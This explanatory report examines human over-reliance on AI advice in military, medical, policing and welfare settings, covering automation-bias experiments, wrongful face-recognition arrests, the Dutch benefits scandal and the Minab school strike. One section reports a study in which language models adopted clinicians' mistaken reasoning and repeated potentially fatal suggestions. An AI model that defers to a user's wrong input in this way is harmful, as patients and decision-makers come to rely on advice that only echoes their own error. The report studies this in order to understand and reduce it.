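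After answering, each cadet usually saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The cadet could then keep or change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong however the adviser was described.

The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022. The main results cover the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide.

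| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of total | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" the AI's right advice, share of total | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals don't fit that description. Four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The same calculation gives 1,560 for the public. Both figures are close to the reported totals, so the totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI was right. The adjusted rates of 8.3 and 18.2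 per cent better measure how often participants followed wrong advice, because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right.

A bigger problem is that most of the cadets counted as rejecting right advice had probably been right from the start and kept their answer. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258. If cadets stuck to a wrong first answer in 229 of those rounds, almost nine in ten of their first answers in those rounds must have been wrong, yet guessing would get half of them right, and the cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice. The study therefore gives little support to two of its conclusions, that cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as the public and that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups.

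### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help people judge when to trust it. Cadets probably do follow wrong advice less often than the public, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public) do not overlap, but the reason is much less clear.

One possible cause is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public's practice scores averaged 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answer and, on average, lose nothing by taking someone else's. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores came from only five two-way choices, which measure skill very crudely. If every member of the public had guessed at random, the standard deviation of their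 scores would have been 0.22, close to the actual 0.25. Because the scores were mostly luck, adjusting for them cannot remove much of any real difference in skill.

The three years between the surveys also matter. Kahn and colleagues accept that the cadets had seen more of AI by 2025, but argue that the task does not depend on technical knowledge. Recognising a wing tip does not, but deciding whether to believe an algorithm might. The cadets were more sceptical than the public. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

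But neither participants' background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted who followed wrong advice, once the analysis controlled for group. If education protected the cadets, it probably did so through something other than the knowledge of AI that the survey measured. The cadets switched about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI, so they may just have been less willing to change their minds.

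The study's tables show that cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the public 23 per cent, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public in both versions, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.

Finally, the cadets were volunteers. The course director invited 529, and 45 per cent completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadet sample was 72 per cent male and the public sample 43 per cent, though the analysis adjusted for sex.

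### Does knowing more about AI help?

The 702 members of the public came from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), that gave 9,000 adults the same task. The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

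Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If they are right, an introductory course could make a complete novice more inclined to rely on AI, and only deeper training would reverse that.

However, the survey counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measured how willing people were to follow AI, not how often they made mistakes. The far end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents got both questions about AI fully right.

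Evidence from medicine suggests that AI training does not always protect professionals from wrong advice. In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* and cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians' diagnoses less accurate even though the physicians had received AI-literacy training.

### Physicians who saw citations

Many AI products now show the sources for their answers so that users can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what physicians do with such sources. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, for a total of 736 decisions.

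The physician first answered alone. The next screen showed the answer from CORA, which searches medical guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds. The physician judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look alone.

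In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these, or 65 per cent, but this share varied greatly with their opinion of the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | CORA right, physician wrong: switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supports CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
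| At least one supports it | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |

Resistance to wrong advice fell from 92 to 35 per cent when physicians found the citations convincing, but the study cannot show that the citations caused the drop. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and good and bad citations were not assigned at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have judged the cited passages more generously. The sample was also small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 35 per cent figure runs from 17 to 53 per cent.

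Trusting a supportive citation was also a reasonable policy. For questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93 per cent of the time when most of them thought the cited passage supported its answer, and 66 per cent of the time when they did not. The policy failed when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. A target file can have the same weakness. An officer who opens the source behind the label "communications post" may find a clear photograph of an aerial, which is relevant but does not show who uses the building.

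### Pathologists who rarely saw a wrong answer

The figures of 0.2 and 77.5 per cent both come from a trial of software for diagnosing lung disease from tissue slides. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists each read 658 cases twice, once with the software's prediction and once without, in random order and with a four-week break between readings. Across the 5,264 pairs of readings, accuracy was 91.7 per cent with the software and 83.2 per cent without it.

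In 32 pairs, or 0.6 per cent, a pathologist was right without the software and wrong with it. This low rate of harm is weak evidence of how well pathologists resist wrong advice, because they rarely received any. The software was wrong in only 120 readings, probably from just 15 cases, since all eight pathologists read every case.

In 93 of those 120 readings, or 77.5 per cent, the final diagnosis matched the software's mistake. That figure probably overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the software. These were probably cases that were hard for both the pathologist and the software. In the other 12, or 0.2 per cent of all 5,264 pairs, the pathologist was right alone but adopted the wrong prediction when shown it.

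The published numbers allow a fairer estimate. Of the 120 readings with a wrong prediction, 26 ended in a right diagnosis, 93 matched the prediction and one was wrong in some other way. Pathologists were right without the software in at most 39 of them: the 12 in which they gave up a right answer, the 26 that ended in a right diagnosis and the one with a different wrong diagnosis. They therefore gave up at least 31 per cent of their right answers (12 of 39). That is close to the 35 per cent of Chanda's physicians who gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong.

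Of the 32 losses, 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Even some of those 12 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because the two readings were weeks apart and a pathologist who looks at the same slide twice does not always reach the same conclusion.

Pathologists using the software made the wrong diagnosis in about 437 readings. In roughly 340 of these, the software had shown the right diagnosis and the pathologist chose another. In the other 94, the software's prediction was also wrong.

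### Experiments with planted errors

Some researchers make the advice wrong on purpose. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that ran from April 2022 to January 2023. Clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

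A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their own baseline, while a model that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points. The image-based explanations did not reduce this loss. In another study, summarised in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations themselves contained errors.

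The largest effect comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

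These falls in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading. For a radiologist who would have got 65 per cent right alone, the fall includes the lost benefit of right advice as well as the harm from wrong advice. Jabbour's figure of 11.3 points measures only the harm.

### Why the results differ so much

Wrong advice can only spoil a decision if the person would otherwise have been right. The table gives the share of all decisions that wrong advice spoiled in each study. This is the share in which someone who would have been right got wrong advice, multiplied by the share of those in which they followed it. The figures for cadets and the public assume that their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice, which may not be true because the later rounds had a time limit.

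| Group | Wrong advice meets a right answer | Person gives way | Decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | At most 0.7% of readings | At least 31% | 0.2% |
| Physicians | 6.5% of decisions | 35% | 2.3% |
| Public | About 26% of rounds | About 35% | 9.0% |
| Cadets | About 39% of rounds | About 10% | 3.9% |

Pathologists, physicians and the public followed wrong advice at about the same rate. The share of decisions spoiled by wrong advice ranged from 0.2 to 9 per cent, mostly because some advisers were wrong more often than others. The cadets seem to have followed wrong advice much less often.

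The cadets could check the advice against a guide, which most of them could evidently use. Members of the public scored little better than chance with the same guide. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that people defer to automation more when its output is harder to verify. Time pressure alone does not explain the pattern, because the cadets had at most ten seconds to identify each aircraft, while the pathologists took a median of 76 seconds with the software.

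The effect of wrong advice also depends on where the errors come from. Software's own errors tend to fall on cases that people also find hard, as the 81 readings in the pathology trial suggest. Errors that researchers plant can fall on easy cases, where people would have been right without the advice, so following it can reduce their accuracy more. A targeting system can produce errors similar to both kinds. Snow may cause a model to fail on images that also confuse an analyst. An outdated record resembles a planted error, because an officer with a fresh photograph and no label might recognise the dental clinic at once.

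The groups also differed in whether they committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The cadets and physicians did, but the radiologists saw the suggestion while they were still deciding, and their results were far worse. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that physicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but those who did were influenced especially when the AI's output came early and with little help in interpreting it.

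### What does not carry over to combat

None of these percentages can be used as the error rate of officers who approve targets, because that rate also depends on how often the software is wrong, which armies do not publish. Suppose officers would decide correctly on their own in 80 per cent of the cases that the software gets wrong, but follow the software in a third of those. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, its advice turns about 0.5 per cent of all decisions from right to wrong. If it is wrong in 20 per cent, the figure is about 5 per cent.

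The cadets in the West Point experiment also had an easier task than officers who select targets. Their pictures contained the information they needed, and their guide was reliable. Planners had neither advantage when they mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a procurement headquarters. The cadets answered before they saw the advice, and could keep their answer with a single click. An officer usually sees the software's label first, and may have to justify rejecting it to a commander who wants more targets.

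People tend to stop checking a system after a long run of correct results. The experiment could not reproduce this because wrong advice was common and the survey had only ten rounds, with a median completion time of 12 minutes. Dratsch's study came slightly closer, with a run of ten mammograms with correct advice.

Higher stakes could raise or lower the error rate. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more serious, and an officer who knows that a mistake could kill patients may look harder than a student earning course credit. But fatigue, fear and a queue of other targets could easily outweigh that caution. The medical experiments do not show which effect is stronger, because most also took place outside normal work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that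 most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations.

The experiment could not measure omission errors, which are what people miss when a system gives no advice, because participants had no chance to revise their answers when no advice arrived.

Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers in mid-career or later.

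Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the message described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgement, which it would be if the labels were accurate. But the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others, and the cadets had no way to find out. This suggests that an army's own description of its software could mislead even careful officers unless someone shows them the error rates.

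## What happens when the three failures combine?

Data errors and algorithmic bias make recommendations wrong, and over-reliance leads people to act on them. The number of wrong actions is the product of three quantities:

wrong actions = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people accept

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. (The figures in this and the worked examples below are invented.) A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 10 through. A reviewer who reads the same faulty record the software used might catch only 10 per cent and let 45 through. The number of wrong actions is the number of recommendations multiplied by the software's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer misses, so doubling all three produces eight times as many wrong actions.

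The share of alerts that are wrong is 100 per cent minus the precision, but organisations sometimes publish a different error rate. Police in Western Australia reported that a live face recognition trial in 2026 scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. According to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the police published an error rate of 0.0009 per cent, which is the eight incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.8 per cent.

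### Errors that every reviewer misses

If a second reviewer also catches 80 per cent of errors, independently of the first, two of the 50 errors get through on average. But suppose 40 of the 50 are in a record that both reviewers trust, so that neither can catch them. The reviewers miss an average of 0.4 of the other 10 errors, so about 40 get through in all.

That is the effect of shared-source error. If *W* recommendations are wrong, *S* of them because of a source that every reviewer trusts, and each of *k* independent reviewers misses a share *m* of the rest, the number that get through is

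*S* + (*W* − *S*) × *m*^*k*

Adding reviewers reduces only the second part.

| Errors in the trusted record, out of 50 | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 14 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 42 | 40.4 | 40.1 |

Even when only a tenth of the errors come from the trusted record, they make up most of what two reviewers let through.

A headquarters could easily miss the problem. If it tests its reviewers with mistakes that are visible in a photograph, each reviewer will score 80 per cent, and the headquarters will expect two wrong strikes instead of 40.

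Separate organisations can also rely on the same source. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler describe how three Maryland counties came to seek the same innocent woman, Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national mailing list, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. Yu and Wessler both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her.

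The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told the other two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. A detective in the third county might reasonably have thought that other police had already established who the suspect was. But detectives had identified Williams only from one unverified match and their own impression that she looked like the suspect, and she spent six months in jail.

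### When review widens a bias

Suppose software makes 500 recommendations about each of two groups, and reviewers are better at catching its mistakes in one group than in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 10 | 40 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| People harmed | 2 | 24 |

The software wrongly flags four times as many people in group B as in group A, and reviewers are three times as likely to let an error through when it affects group B (60 per cent against 20). Group B therefore suffers 12 times as much harm after review. An audit of the software alone would find a ratio of 4 to 1, and an audit of the reviewers alone might find only that they catch 48 per cent of errors overall.

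Reviewers could do worse on group B if they share the prejudice that shaped the training data or cannot read the group's language. The group's records may also be less detailed, leaving reviewers less evidence to contradict a wrong flag.

Review can also reduce a bias. If reviewers knew the software was unreliable for group B and checked those cases carefully enough to catch 95 per cent of the errors, two people would be harmed in each group.

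### Errors that return as data

When an organisation stores approved recommendations as confirmed cases, poor review makes its software look more accurate. Suppose reviewers accept all 950 of the correct recommendations in the first example. If they catch 80 per cent of the 50 errors, they approve 960 recommendations, and the software appears to have been right 96 per cent of the time. If they catch only 10 per cent, they approve 995, and the apparent accuracy rises to 99.5 per cent. The true figure is 95 per cent in both cases. A commander who trusts the archive might take the higher score as a reason to cut checking further.

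The next model then trains on the archive, which contains 10 false examples after careful review and 45 after careless review. If most of the 45 are alike, the new model will flag more cases like them.

A loop can also form when every record is true. Imagine two districts with equal amounts of crime. By chance, police record 55 offences in the north one month and 45 in the south, so the software sends all its extra patrols north. Those officers notice offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, and the next month's figures are 70 in the north and 40 in the south. The patrols go north again. A model trained on these figures will treat the north as 75 per cent more dangerous, although the districts differ only in how heavily they were patrolled.

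### How a user's guess steers the model

Language models can create a much faster loop, in which a user's mistake comes back as seemingly independent advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They first gave a model only the description of the patient and asked for possible diagnoses and next steps. They then gave it the same description with a clinician's reasoning, but still told it to do its own analysis. They did this 20 times per case with each of 21 versions of eight models.

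When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models' lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. One version of Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected, while GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. The fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 model versions.

GPT-5 without extended reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 75.5 per cent of runs when it saw only the case, and in 65.1 per cent after misleading input. A hospital using it to catch doctors' mistakes would therefore catch fewer of them when the doctor had already given the model a mistaken opinion. With more reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 4.4 percentage points.

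The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step might do. Of the steps that could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent in at least one of its 20 runs and 29.6 per cent in more than half of the runs. Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1 per cent at least once.

The models gained more from good input than they lost from bad input. An expert's reasoning raised the rate at which they listed the right diagnosis by 20.4 points on average. But the expert's list always contained the answer, so some of this gain probably came from copying. A doctor can't easily tell whether a model that agrees with her reached the same conclusion independently or repeated what she wrote.

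A model that is harder to talk out of a right diagnosis can also be harder to talk out of a wrong one. When the researchers argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a right one 97 per cent of the time, while the reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so at most 7.3 per cent of the time. But when the models were wrong and the researchers argued for the right diagnosis, GPT-4o always switched, while the reasoning versions of GPT-5 switched only about 27 per cent of the time.

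Lopez and colleagues used written cases, scripted clinicians and models released in 2024 and 2025, and did not measure what doctors would have done with the answers. They also found a simple partial remedy. In the three models they tried it on, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident recovered the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading input.

An analyst could cause the same problem by asking an assistant whether "this communications post" is still active, because the question contains the label that needs checking.

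### Speed and volume

Faster work can increase all three quantities in the formula.

| | Slow week | Fast week |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 5% | 8% |
| Share of wrong ones that people accept | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong actions per day | 1 | 40 |

In this example, ten times as many recommendations lead to 40 times as many wrong actions. A larger share of the recommendations are wrong because headquarters lowers the threshold to fill a longer list and nobody has time to update old records. Reviewers also accept a larger share because they have less time per case.

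Speed also increases the damage an error does before anyone discovers it. If investigators need two weeks to find the cause of the mistakes, the slow headquarters will have carried out 14 wrong actions and the fast one 560. The feedback loops also speed up, because more unverified approvals enter the archive before the next round of training.

These increases are avoidable. If software sorts a thousand photographs in the time people once needed for a hundred, a commander can keep the number of strikes the same and spend the saved hours checking. The share of errors that people accept could then fall.

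### A face match in Detroit

Most of these links appear in the arrest of Robert Williams. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Williams for the theft in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. At the time of the theft, he was driving home from work, outside the city.

The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from Williams's lawsuit against the city. It gives his side of the case, but it also quotes James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, who called the detective's work "sloppy" and conceded that the image was blurry.

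The chain of failures began with that image. The cameras filmed the thief from above and at a distance, and his baseball cap shaded his face. A detective took a still from the video and sent it for a face recognition search.

The Michigan State Police ran the search, and it returned Williams's expired driving licence photo. The state also held a newer photo of him that did not come up as a likely match, which should have raised doubts. The report did not give a similarity score or list the other candidates, and Detroit police did not ask for them. It did carry a prominent warning that the result was only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest.

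Algorithmic bias may have contributed. Williams is Black, and NIST had found large differences in false-positive rates between demographic groups. According to the complaint, one company whose products were recommended for Detroit's system had algorithms that performed much worse on Black people than on white people. But NIST tested good photographs, so its figures do not give the error rate for a dark, blurry still. One false match is also not enough to show that bias caused it.

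The line-up then made the one match look like two pieces of evidence. A shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but police never got an identification from any of the staff who were there. The detective instead showed six photographs to a security consultant who had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video. Another officer had told her that face recognition had already produced a match, and she picked Williams while holding a still from the video to compare the faces.

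The warrant request reported a face recognition "hit" and the consultant's identification but omitted that she was not an eyewitness. A sergeant from the timekeeping office approved it because no supervisor in the detective's chain of command was there. The prosecutor's office and a magistrate approved it next, and the detective sent neither of them the video. Everyone in this process relied on one poor recording or a description of it.

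Eurasia Review's article proposes a useful test for such cases, which is to ask what independent evidence connects the person with the crime once the software's suggestion is set aside. There was no such evidence in Williams's case.

### Why a line-up repeats the match

The consultant had seen only the video, but a line-up built on a face match can mislead even a real eyewitness. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a Florida man, Robert Dillon, explains why. Face recognition software searches for faces that resemble the culprit's, so an innocent person it picks will usually look like the culprit. Police then choose the other photographs to resemble that person rather than the culprit. The innocent suspect is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory.

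A witness's identification is weaker evidence when police found the suspect through a face match, because the witness may pick an innocent person who looks like the culprit. Suppose a face match is right half the time, and a witness who sees six photographs picks the real culprit 60 per cent of the time. If police had found an innocent suspect without face matching, the witness would pick him about one time in six by chance, so being picked would raise the probability that a suspect is guilty from 50 to 78 per cent. But if the witness picks an innocent lookalike half the time, being picked raises that probability only from 50 to 55 per cent.

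In Dillon's case, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the complaint, a sergeant reported a "93% match" with Dillon, although such a score is not a probability. The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from six photographs. She had said that the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The complaint says the officer left all of this out of his warrant application.

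The police dispute how much weight they give to such matches. After a similar arrest in 2025–26, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been the deciding factor. But Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) found that the only other investigative technique identified in that case was a photo line-up. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed not to hold a line-up based solely on a face recognition lead. The ACLU's summary of the agreement (2024) calls combining the two "essentially" a rigged line-up.

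### When the photograph is of the wrong person

A face match can be correct and still lead police to an innocent person. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender who sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The software identified the man in the photographs, and police arrested him. The data error was the assumption that the photographs showed their sender.

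Police in Fargo, North Dakota, made a similar assumption about Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. Someone had used a fake identity card to steal from banks, and the software linked the photo on the card to Lipps. The police chief at the time later admitted that his officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian report based on ABC News. Lipps spent more than five months in custody.

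Police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Fox News. That detail comes from Lipps's lawsuit. If it is right, the outcome depended on the people who received the match, since the software gave both forces the same one.

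### How many wrongful arrests?

In late September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, Attack of the Fanboy reports. The ACLU had counted 14 in April and 15 by July. In more than half of the 15, it said, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a photo line-up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure of at least nine as of March 2026.

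The total may already be higher. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was not on the ACLU's April list. Police in Kentucky arrested him in 2024 for cheque fraud. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit continue, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

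These counts are minimums, because a case becomes known only if the person finds out that police used face recognition. An ACLU lawyer says some officers deliberately avoid making notes about it. The counts also do not show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody publishes the total number of US searches. In Britain, police run more than 25,000 searches a month on a single national database, according to a government consultation that Eurasia Review cites.

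Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. This may be because the software makes more false matches for Black people, because police search for Black suspects more often, or because police check less carefully before arresting them. Dillon, however, is white. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests. These algorithms would reduce the bias, but they would still return lookalikes when the culprit is not in the database.

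### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. A parliamentary inquiry called its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The government resigned the following month and promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent.

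From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for their risk of being incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores.

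The checks that a model of this kind prompts can seem to confirm its bias. Suppose one form in ten contains a small mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality, and officials review 5 per cent of the forms from Dutch citizens and 20 per cent of those from other applicants. For every 1,000 forms from each group, they will find five mistakes by Dutch citizens and 20 by the others. If engineers count the mistakes found but ignore how many forms were checked, the next model will predict four times as many mistakes from the other applicants.

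Amnesty also found that officials received no explanation for the model's high scores. They could not tell whether a score reflected an odd invoice or the applicant's nationality, so they could not reject a bad reason. An official who knows only that the model flagged a file will probably keep looking until they find a problem, and many long forms contain some mistake.

The authority then treated small mistakes harshly. A family could lose its benefit for the whole year over a missing signature or a shortfall in its own share of the childcare costs. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90 per cent of that. A mother who can prove payments of only €9,900 has received €90 too much, but under the all-or-nothing approach she would have to repay the full €9,000. She counts as one case in the formula for wrong actions whether she has to repay €90 or €9,000.

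Officials could also treat a mistake on a form as apparent fraud by classifying the debt as the result of intent or gross negligence. This classification generally barred the parent from an affordable repayment plan.

Parents who appealed faced another shared error, this time about the law. The tax authority held that the law required full repayment, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that interpretation until October 2019. A family could therefore prove on appeal that it had paid nearly all its share of the costs and still owe the whole benefit.

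It is unclear how much of the harm the model caused. Many parents came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency, and officials stopped payments to the agency's clients as a group. Removing nationality from the model would not have protected those families from the all-or-nothing rule.

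## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. US targeting records still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. How the error happened is unusually well documented for a military case. But as in the Dutch benefits scandal, it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the software and how much from the people and records around it.

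Much of the public evidence about the causes comes from two Bloomberg investigations that ran in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* in June and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* in September. The sources for the second include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, all of whom asked for anonymity. Some of the evidence is easier to check, because satellite images of the site are commercially available and Palantir, which makes Maven, has replied publicly. But the accounts of a missed warning, of what staff expected from Maven and of cuts to the civilian-harm team all rest on unnamed sources.

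### How many people died?

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to nearly 200. The most detailed comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who gave a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this toll down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescue workers, also gives a toll of at least 156.

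A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes on the same day, one in Minab and one in the city of Lamerd. According to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026), 22 of them died in Lamerd, which leaves 156 in Minab. The mission may not have counted the Minab deaths independently, because CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* attributes the Minab figures to Iranian officials.

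Other figures are higher. In March, The Jerusalem Post quoted Iranian officials as saying the missiles had killed 168 children, mostly girls. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* also gives 168, citing Iranian state media, but as the total for adults and children. Farida Shaheed, the UN special rapporteur on education, told the Human Rights Council that at least 175 people had died, according to a United Nations transcript. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, and in September it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children.

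The March figures were probably provisional. The prosecutor's later list has fewer children, and 73 of the 120 pupils on it were boys. Estimates for children have since settled between 120 and 123, though nobody has published a final independent count.

### A school in plain sight

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound. Commercial satellite images show that it had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, apparently by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school therefore had markings that a satellite could pick up, unlike the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

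In 2019, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible future targets in Iran noticed the changes and made a note of them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. The information never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the building looked like a school and told one other person.

Accounts differ on how explicit the remark was. Bloomberg's sources describe it as a comment on changes at the site, while the summary above the June article calls it a warning that the site had become a school. The difference matters because a note about new walls could mean that the Revolutionary Guard had tightened its security, whereas the word "school" would have been much harder to misread.

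Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. These failures may have had a common cause, such as reviewers having no simple way to amend the official entry, but they could also have happened by chance. Suppose 160 sites had changed use, each was reviewed four times, and each review had an even chance of leading to a correction. By chance alone, all four reviews would fail for about one site in 16, or about ten sites, and the public would hear only about one that a missile hit.

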